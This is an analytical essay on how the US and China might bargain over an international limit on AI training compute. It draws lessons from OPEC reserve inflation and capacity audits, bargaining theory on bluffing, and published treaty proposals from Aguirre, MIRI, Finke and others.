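If the limit is the average of two states' bids, each state can work out the other's bid from the limit and its own. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Setting the limit at the lowest proposal hides the leader's plan but reveals the follower's. A third rule sets the limit at the median of the two bids and a fixed number, here 10^27. Under Moulin's conditions, neither state can then gain by misreporting. Both bids stay hidden only if the fixed number is between them, in which case each state learns only which side of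 that number the other is on. If both bids are above it, the lower bid becomes the limit and the state with the higher bid learns it exactly.

Both states would have to trust whoever opens the bids not to leak them, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Cryptography offers an alternative. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth to each other or anyone else, and later methods extend the idea to other calculations. Two governments could use one of these methods to find the middle value without an intermediary. This would protect the bids during the calculation, but not the cables or emails in which a government had told its delegation what to bid.

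## Oil quotas and the gains from overstating capacity

A government that wants to keep its plans secret can also lie about them. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has long experience of this, because its members have bargained over production quotas since 1982, often using figures they reported themselves.

OPEC sets a separate quota for each member, as the EU did with its carbon caps, so members have more reason to exaggerate than states would under one common training limit. An OPEC member that overstates its capacity can also take output from the others. Suppose two producers can each pump 5 million barrels a day and share a ceiling of 8 million in proportion to capacity, so each gets 4 million. If one falsely claims a capacity of 6 million, its quota rises to 4.36 million and the other's falls to 3.64 million.

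### The reserve jumps of the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1988, five Gulf producers added 237 billion barrels to their declared reserves, the oil they expect to be able to extract. In *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), Ali Hussain, a researcher at OPEC until 1986, dates each increase. The table compares his figures with those in *Further Reflections on Middle East Reserves*, from the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO). ASPO argued that world production would soon decline, so it had a reason to look for exaggerated reserves.

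| Country | Increase (billion barrels) and year, Hussain | Before and after (billion barrels), ASPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 26 in 1984 | 64 to 90 |
| United Arab Emirates | 64 in 1986 | 31 to 92 (Abu Dhabi only) |
| Iran | 34 in 1986 | 49 to 93 |
| Iraq | 28 in 1987 | 47 to 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 85 in 1988 | 170 to 258 |

The dates of the jumps in estimated reserves vary by source. US government data, shown in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991 (billions of barrels)*, put Kuwait's jump in 1985, Iraq's in 1988 and Saudi Arabia's in 1990.

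The usual explanation is that these countries wanted larger quotas. Hussain writes that a country's quota at the time depended partly on its reserves. According to ASPO, Kuwait announced a further increase to 92 billion barrels in 1987, and several rivals responded by matching or exceeding it. Abu Dhabi declared 92 billion, Iran 93 billion and Iraq 100 billion.

Geologists in three countries are unlikely to have independently arrived at almost the same number. The figures also barely changed afterwards. Kuwait declared reserves of 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, while pumping 7.8 billion in total. For that to be accurate, new discoveries and revisions would have had to replace production almost exactly for twelve years.

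A rival explanation is that the old figures were too low. Engineers learn more about a field as they drill it, and most of the growth in Middle Eastern reserves since 1970 came from developing old fields. Every field that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iran were operating in 1990 dated from before 1970. Large upward revisions could therefore have been reasonable even without new discoveries, though this doesn't explain why the revisions came so suddenly or why the totals matched.

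Another account starts with Venezuela, which doubled its reported reserves in 1988 by counting 20 billion barrels of heavy oil it had known about for years. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves*, this raised Venezuela's quota, perhaps unintentionally, and other members retaliated with huge increases in their own reported reserves. An Iranian official later confirmed this account. But by Hussain's dates, four of the five Gulf increases came before 1988, so Venezuela could have provoked only the Saudi one. According to the article, nobody knows whether the new figures were too high or the old ones too low.

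Quotas probably did motivate at least the countries that copied Kuwait. Nobody outside these governments can determine how much of the added oil was fictitious. Owen (2010) notes that OPEC's published data had never had an independent audit.

### Whether the higher figures paid

OPEC never agreed on a formula that would have rewarded larger reserves. In 1986 it studied eight possible criteria for quotas, including reserves, production capacity, past output, population and foreign debt. Rafael Sandrea, a petroleum engineer, describes the objections to these criteria in the Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003). Many members regarded their reserves as a state secret, for instance, and a quota based on debt would have rewarded bad financial management. MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (November 1988) reported that the search for a "scientific" formula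 had failed because members couldn't agree how much weight to give each factor.

Sandrea therefore thinks that members raised their reserves in anticipation of a quota system based on them. By his comparison, OPEC countries reported almost five times the reserves that other producers needed for the same output, and the figures became useless for setting quotas. When OPEC revised its quotas in 1993, it used production capacity instead. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Venezuela and Qatar got large increases, and the other members got less, including the United Arab Emirates, which had tripled its declared reserves.

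A higher quota was also worth less than it seemed, because OPEC could not enforce its quotas. In September 2002, members were pumping almost 2 million barrels a day more than their ceiling of 21.7 million. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan finds that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. If he is right, lying about reserves gained them little oil revenue. Governments that expected inspectors to enforce a training limit would have more to gain from a successful lie.

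### Audits of production capacity

Reserves are a poor guide to how much a country can pump this year. The Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* reported on a study from the end of the 1980s, when declared reserves had just soared. Capacity can fall while declared reserves rise, because a country can have plenty of oil in the ground but too few working wells. Capacity is also harder to fake than reserves, because a country that claims it can pump 5 million barrels a day might have to do so.

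Sandrea proposed requiring OPEC members to prove their capacity by producing at their maximum for 30 days at least once a year. A committee would coordinate the tests, and OPEC would update its quotas annually. An equivalent test of a planned training run would mean carrying out the run, which a training limit is meant to prevent.

Capacity became the main issue again in OPEC+, the alliance of OPEC, Russia and other producers. Its members argue over baselines, the production levels from which each calculates its cuts. As The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* explains, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq had expanded their capacity and wanted higher quotas, while some African members' capacity was declining. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after getting a lower target than it requested.

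In November 2025 the ministers approved an annual capacity audit. They defined a country's capacity as the average output it can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The Texas consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess 19 of the 22 members, according to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to being assessed by an American firm. A different consultant would assess Russia and Venezuela, and Iran's figure would come from its actual output.

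Enterprise, a business news service, reported that every member's quota would then be the same percentage of its capacity. If the percentage were 80, an extra 300,000 barrels a day of assessed capacity would raise a member's quota by 240,000 barrels a day.

Iraq and the auditors now disagree by roughly that amount. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* cites a Bloomberg report that the auditors put Iraq's capacity at 5 million barrels a day, while Iraq put it at 5.2 million. Reuters gives the auditors' figure as 4.9 million. OPEC's secretary-general called the assessment "independent and objective", but Kazakhstan also thought its own figure was too low.

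The audit was supposed to determine quotas for 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq held up the results at the 29 November meeting. Members can hold further talks with the consultants until the end of March. The group intends to use the findings at its next meeting in June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Existing targets stay in force for the first quarter.

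The day after the meeting, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said his country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. That is 13% more than the capacity Iraq reportedly claims, so he was either including planned expansion or making an opening bid. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) cites a senior Iraqi energy official who said that Saudi Arabia had refused a higher quota and that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its OPEC membership. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Iraq's oil ministry denied both the threat and the quarrel. The threat was believable because the United Arab Emirates had left in May after years of asking for a higher quota, and because Washington was pressing Iraq to leave too.

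The auditors have probably narrowed the range of plausible claims. Iraq's figure differs from theirs by 4% to 6%, whereas in the 1980s Iraq roughly doubled its declared reserves. Part of the improvement comes from measuring capacity instead of reserves, since output is much easier to observe than oil underground. But the auditors still have to judge what a country could produce in normal conditions. Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million. It can argue that the war with Ukraine has reduced its output only temporarily, and an auditor has to guess how long the shortfall will last.

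### What a false plan could gain in AI talks

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the costs. One of his answers is that each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. They can't solve this by talking, because a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one. Fearon also discusses states that hide their strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, and Japan could not have shown them why they were wrong without giving away military advantages.

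The earlier bargaining example, in which a deal is worth 0.6 to the leader and 1.0 to the follower, shows how much the leader could gain by lying. Suppose each knows how much the other values a deal, the leader exaggerates its plan, the follower believes it, and they settle on the Nash solution.

| Plan the leader claims | Lowest limit it seems to accept | Agreed limit | Leader's real gain | Follower's gain |
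|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10^27 (true) | 7.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 7.9 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 1.9 × 10^28 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^27 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^27 | none | 0 | 0 |

A claim of 7.9 × 10^27, a little over two and a half times the true figure, gets the leader almost exactly the limit it wants. If it exaggerates more, the limit ends up higher than it wants. At a claim of 2.5 × 10^28 there is no deal, because the leader seems to need at least 6.3 × 10^27 and the follower will accept no more than 5.0 × 10^27. The leader could then lower its claim, but it would have to explain why it needed so much less, and the follower would doubt whatever it claimed next.

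The follower can lie in the other direction and understate its plans. If it claims to plan only 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, the agreed limit falls to about 8.7 × 10^26. The follower's gain rises from 0.41 to 0.76, and the leader's drops to 0.06. If the follower claims to plan less than about 7.5 × 10^25, no deal is possible.

If both sides lie, they can fail to reach a deal even when either lie would have succeeded alone. Suppose the leader claims 7.9 × 10^27 and the follower claims 10^26. The leader then seems to reject any limit below 2.0 × 10^27, and the follower any limit above 10^27, although both would actually accept anything from 7.5 × 10^26 to 5.0 × 10^27. Neither would necessarily discover the mistake, since each would just think the other was being unreasonable.

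A follower might instead overstate its plan to look stronger. A leader that expects an easy win has little need for a treaty, so the follower wants it to fear a close race. Claiming a larger plan pushes the limit up by making the follower seem to want a higher one, but it may also push the limit down by making the leader value a deal more. The limit falls only if the second effect is larger. For example, doubling the claimed plan adds 0.30 to the follower's apparent ideal limit, so the leader's value for a deal must rise by more than 0.30.

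States can also bluff about how much they want an agreement. If the leader convinced the follower that a deal was worth only 0.2 to the leader, it would get its ideal limit without lying about its plan. A threat to walk out, like the one attributed to Iraq, is meant to make a state seem to value a deal less. Such a bluff may be safer than lying about a plan, because inspectors can't measure how much a government fears a race.

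### What limits bluffing

Visible construction makes very large exaggerations implausible. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, a run of 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 4.1 million H100-equivalents for ninety days, more than twice what Epoch AI expects the site to hold in early 2027. But a run of 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP would need only about 1.3 million, well within that projection. Outsiders could therefore detect the larger exaggeration, which would ruin the talks, but not the smaller one, which would succeed.

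Understatement is harder to disprove. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger has nearly five times that many, but the follower can say that the other chips serve customers or run experiments, which may well be true.

A state could back up an exaggerated plan by building capacity for it. Fearon argues that a signal is convincing if it costs enough to make a bluffing state hesitate to send it. Unused oil wells are expensive, and Sandrea reports the complaint that capacity-based quotas favour countries rich enough to keep some spare. But producers also have other reasons to hold spare capacity, which weakens the signal. In *OPEC's Impact on Oil Price Volatility*, Pierru, Smith and Zamrik estimate that OPEC's use of spare capacity reduced swings in the oil price, perhaps by half. Spare AI chips are an even weaker signal, because their owner can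 rent them out or use them for existing models.

Rewarding capacity also encourages states to build it. Saudi Arabia's energy minister presented this as an advantage of the new audit, saying it "rewards those who invest". In September 2026, the Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* noted that countries with new capacity had an incentive to seek higher baselines. The same rule would be harmful in an AI treaty. If two governments knew their chip stocks would influence the limit, each would have a reason to build more data centres before the talks. If the talks then failed, those data centres would make a race faster.

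Concern for reputation may deter lying less than one would expect. Suppose the leader claims to plan a run of 7.9 × 10^27, gets a limit of 3.2 × 10^27 and carries out its real plan of 3 × 10^27. It appears to have made a large sacrifice and to be using nearly all of its limit, so its conduct doesn't reveal the lie. A follower that understated its plan is easier to catch, because its run would be five times the size it had claimed. But it could say that its plans had changed, as they often do in AI.

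Auditors could check chip counts much as DeGolyer and MacNaughton checked oilfields, but the two governments would have to agree on an auditor. If China refused an American firm, as three OPEC+ members did, each country might have its own auditor and its own way of estimating chip performance. Company records would be better evidence of intentions than a chip count, but they would also be the most sensitive thing an inspector could ask for.

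### The ratchet effect

A rule can also change behaviour before anyone makes a claim. Economists studying Soviet factories found that managers held back output because planners would raise next year's target if they saw how much the factory could produce. This is called the ratchet effect. A rule that bases future allowances on current use creates the opposite incentive, so people use more than they need.

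OPEC has long known about the second problem, which Sandrea lists among the objections to quotas based on past output: they tempt producers to pump more whenever demand is high. The 2025 audit nevertheless used this method for Iran, setting its 2027 capacity at its average output in August, September and October 2026. The ministers announced this eight months in advance, so Iran had a reason to pump as much as it could in those three months. The war that began in February also made output in those months a poor guide to what Iran could produce in peacetime.

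Suppose a treaty sets each year's training limit at twice the largest run of the year before. If the leader trains at 4 × 10^27 FLOP instead of the 3 × 10^27 it needs, next year's limit is 8 × 10^27 instead of 6 × 10^27. The follower gets the same higher limit, so inflating the run is less attractive than it would be with separate quotas. But if the follower lacks the chips to use the higher limit, the leader would lose little by sharing it.

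Hiding ability becomes a problem if the treaty lowers the limit as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year to keep capability constant. If developers revealed only a halving to inspectors, the limit would fall to 5 × 10^26, which is 50% higher than intended. Such concealment would be hard to detect because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

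The European Commission's remedy, a base year already on record, would work for an AI treaty only if the two governments had reliable figures for past runs. They could also average several years to reduce the effect of one inflated run, but with fivefold annual growth, the latest year makes up about 80% of an ordinary average, so a large final run would still dominate it. If they averaged the logarithms over five years instead, doubling the last run would raise the result by only 15%. But the result would be about 1/25 the size of the latest run, so the governments would have to negotiate a growth factor to bring it up to date.

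## The AI limits proposed so far

The researchers and campaigners who have published numbers for an AI training limit have no training runs to protect. Their proposals show what limit someone might choose for the sake of safety, but are a poor guide to what a government would ask for. A government may argue for a limit that suits its own training plans, as OPEC members argue for quotas that suit their own oilfields.

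*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty. It would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computation and forbid states to transfer, possess or use one.

In early 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*. The April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti and others first published in October 2024, has the same limit, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, also wants developers to get a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The strictest figure, 10^24 FLOP, is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of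 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Koopmanschap and Barten list a fourth ban, at 10^25 FLOP, and attribute it to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper doesn't propose a ban at 10^25. It mentions the figure once, as one that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for "higher scrutiny", and it sets out the mechanisms for a ban without specifying a level. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he may know that the group had a ban at 10^25 in mind.

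The table compares each figure with the largest known run at the time, using Epoch AI's later estimates. Grok 4 set the record in those data in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Date | Limit (FLOP) | Largest known run at the time | Limit as a multiple of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | early 2025 | 10^27 | under 5 × 10^26 | more than 2 |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 (April 2025 edition) | 10^27 | under 5 × 10^26 | more than 2 |
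| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | none (10^25 for scrutiny) | 5 × 10^26 | 1/50 |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | 1/500 |

The limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, although nobody who wrote them had a company to defend. In the worked example, the two states' ideal limits differed by only a factor of six. Honest disagreement about safety can therefore produce a much wider gap than conflicting interests, and a government that wants a particular limit for selfish reasons can probably find an independent researcher who supports a similar one.

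### A limit above every existing run

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a training limit of 10^27 FLOP and notes that no system had yet used that much. He does not derive the number from an estimate of danger, and he accepts that a higher or lower one might turn out to be right as people learn how capability grows with computation.

He could choose a high number because he wants the limit only to prevent a runaway development of superintelligence. He thinks a limit on computation is too blunt to stop less extreme systems that could still disrupt society, unless it is very low. For those systems he relies on licensing and strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if the developer was not careless. A high limit also affects only a few large companies, which makes it easier to enforce.

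Aguirre adds a second limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a model can run after training, which he converts to roughly 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second for *A Narrow Path*. Speed limits cover the computation a model uses when it runs, which training limits do not cover.

Aguirre's way of counting computation makes his limit stricter than it looks. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he counts all the computation that contributed to a model, including the preparation of its data. If a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A Chinese developer that used data generated by GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, would have almost none of its allowance left for its own run. It might not know how much it had left, because companies rarely disclose how much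 computation they used to train their models. American companies that generate data with their own earlier models would also have to count those models' training, but they have the figures.

The appendixes also suggest that the American government begin by asking companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, urging other countries to do the same, and warning that it might lift the pause if they refused. In early 2025 this would not have held back American developers straight away, but by late 2026 it would have stopped any model much larger than GPT-6 Astra. A leader that signed up because the limit seemed generous would have found it restrictive in less than two years.

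### A limit far below the frontier

Scher and colleagues describe their limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10^24. MIRI, explaining the number separately, calls it far below what today's frontier models use. Both descriptions are fair, because the limit is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 but a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many developers besides the richest companies. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

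MIRI wants the limit set below the existing frontier models. It does not think these models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it doesn't know how far above them the danger begins. Forecasts based on smaller training runs can't show where, because they assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver ought to brake hard.

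There are also signs that the cliff may be close. MIRI notes that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would make the treaty much harder to enforce, because inspectors can interview human researchers about their work but would struggle to find a program doing the same work in secret.

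In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also helped write the MIRI treaty, explains why a limit that comes too late may not work at all. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest openly released models fit into about a terabyte, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If developers trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. A limit set too high is therefore much harder to correct than one set too low. In terms of the worked example, these researchers want a limit well below the middle of their uncertainty because they think the loss from a high limit is far greater than the loss from a low one.

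The draft allows for some progress before it takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one or two years after publication. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after 15 months a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-R1's. So a limit that looked severe when MIRI published it might allow new models about as good as DeepSeek-R1 by the time it took effect.

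Barnett cites estimates that training efficiency improves between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP after a year to keep capability constant. This is why the draft also restricts research. Inspectors would check that every run above 10^22 FLOP used only methods on an approved list.

For that check, the developer would have to show the treaty's technical staff all its training code and data before such a run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in. Coe and Vaynman's objection to intrusive inspection applies more strongly to this draft than to a training limit alone, because the inspectors would learn a rival's methods as well as the size of its runs.

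### What happens to existing models

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before it takes effect, whatever their size. This exemption is partly unavoidable, since anyone can download many of these models and no inspector could recall them. Developers could train an existing model further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

This second limit may be the hardest to police, because owners would not have to declare clusters of 16 or fewer H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a cluster of 16 needs 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, so it would reach 10^23 in about ten weeks. It would take two years to reach the threshold for the main ban.

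The treatment of existing models also changes which state gains. In the worked example, a common limit below both plans removed all of the leader's planned advantage. Under the draft treaty, the United States would give up its next models but keep its current ones, and China could not legally train a model to match them. The result resembles the pause in Gan's model, which freezes the gap between the two sides. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. That seems too pessimistic in the short run, although Chinese developers could still close some of the gap with the further training the draft permits.

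Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical limit, and the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for one below the existing maximum. Neither fits very well. The nuclear agencies had almost 21 months to finish their larger tests before the limit took effect. The naval powers accepted a limit below what they already had, but they scrapped dozens of battleships to meet it, whereas the AI draft would leave the equivalent AI systems in use.

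### Who could change the number

Several of these proposals assume the first limit will be wrong, and they differ on who should correct it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would run the treaty from day to day under an Executive Council, whose initial two members would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body could change the limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Council decisions need consensus, so either country could block a permanent change.

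This makes an emergency cut easy to start but hard to keep. Suppose a new training method makes runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the head of the technical body halves the limit. If one government profits from the new method, it can refuse to approve the cut, and the limit returns to 10^24 a month later. A veto favours whichever state prefers the existing limit, as Hovi and Sprinz observed of international rules in general. The council also appoints and can recall the head of the technical body, who would hesitate to cut a limit that one of the council's two members wanted to keep.

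Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly, test models on a broad set of tasks, and adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than the previous best. This is closer to a formula, so it leaves less to bargain over. But developers who wanted a higher limit would have a reason to hide efficient methods or make their models do badly on the tests, much as Soviet factories held back output to keep their targets low.

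Finke proposes that states raise a training limit in steps as they meet agreed conditions. A large enough final step would amount to ending the treaty. He reviewed the exit rules of earlier agreements, including the naval and nuclear ones, and found that none set out what had to happen before the restrictions could end. Most only describe how a dissatisfied state may leave.

It is difficult to write a condition that measures safety and that nobody can manipulate. If the states agreed to raise the limit after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who opposed the increase could cause an accident. If they required a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output, companies would tailor their models to that particular test. Finke therefore recommends that the states set up an organisation to draft the conditions while a first limit is in force. The treaty would last five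 years. If the states had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend it by two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

Finke's expiry date reverses the bargaining advantage in Scher and colleagues' draft, which keeps the limit in place if the two governments disagree. Finke's limit eventually expires, so the state that objects to it most can wait. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 3,000 times larger by the end of the five years. Growth will probably slow, but even at threefold a year they would be 243 times larger. The size and timing of the steps would therefore matter more to the two states than the initial limit.

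*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, relies instead on transparency and case-by-case bargaining. Critics object that it has no procedure for settling disagreements. This is a serious problem because two governments that could not agree might both keep training, and Busch and Wen's model shows that such talks can drag on even between rational parties with nothing to hide. Bargaining over individual runs would also force each side to reveal its plans repeatedly. A fixed limit would reduce these problems but not remove them, since the governments would still have to revise it as training methods improved.

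### Where the governments stand

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

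The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

None of these reported commitments concerns the size of training runs, and no official on either side appears to have proposed a number for a ban. Governments have used size thresholds only for milder rules. For example, an order by President Biden, no longer in force, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

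It is also unclear whether the dialogue should aim for limits at all. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed in July valued talks as a way to learn about China's progress, which requires no agreement. Barnett's argument supports aiming for limits. He does not ask governments to stop development today, but he wants them to preserve the ability to do so, for instance by tracking where AI chips are. Each year of talks without such measures would leave more chips in unknown places and allow more efficient methods to spread, and he considers the spread of methods almost impossible to reverse. He also warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, so a dialogue that openly worked towards a limit for years could make the limit harder to enforce.

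### What each government would probably want

Neither government has published its training plans, so their preferred limits have to be inferred. The largest reported American run took nearly 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the next one would take about 5 × 10^27 in late 2027. With the headroom of 1.8 from the worked example, the American government would ask for a limit of 9 × 10^27, or roughly 10^28. At the same growth rate, the rough estimate for Kimi K3, 2 × 10^25 in July 2026, would rise to about 2 × 10^26 by the end of 2027. In the worked example, the follower asked for between 0.74 and 1.8 times its plan, which here means a limit between 1.5 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26.

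On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 9 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^26 is about 1.3 × 10^27. Aguirre's limit of 10^27, which he chose for safety when it restricted nobody, is close to where two governments that valued a deal equally might settle. The match is a coincidence and depends on uncertain estimates. Both governments would also have to value a deal highly, because their ideal limits would differ by a factor of 45.

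The limit of 10^24 would be much harder for the United States to accept. It would cut the American plan by a factor of 5,000 and the Chinese one by a factor of 200. With the second set of weights from the worked example (a=2, b=1.5, r=1), a leader prefers such a limit to one at its own plan only if half the depth of the cut below the follower's plan exceeds the full size of its own lead, both measured in orders of magnitude. Here those figures are 1.15 and 1.40, so even a leader this worried about its rival would prefer a limit at its own plan. If it feared the shared danger slightly more (r=1.1), the weighted figures would be 1.38 and 1.26, and it would prefer the limit of 10^24.

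The same arithmetic suggests that China would welcome a limit of 10^24, but it leaves out existing models. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that the MIRI draft lets American companies keep using models that nobody else may build. They could instead ask for a ban on possessing or using models above the limit, as in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty. With a limit of 10^24, such a ban would take the best American models out of service, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.
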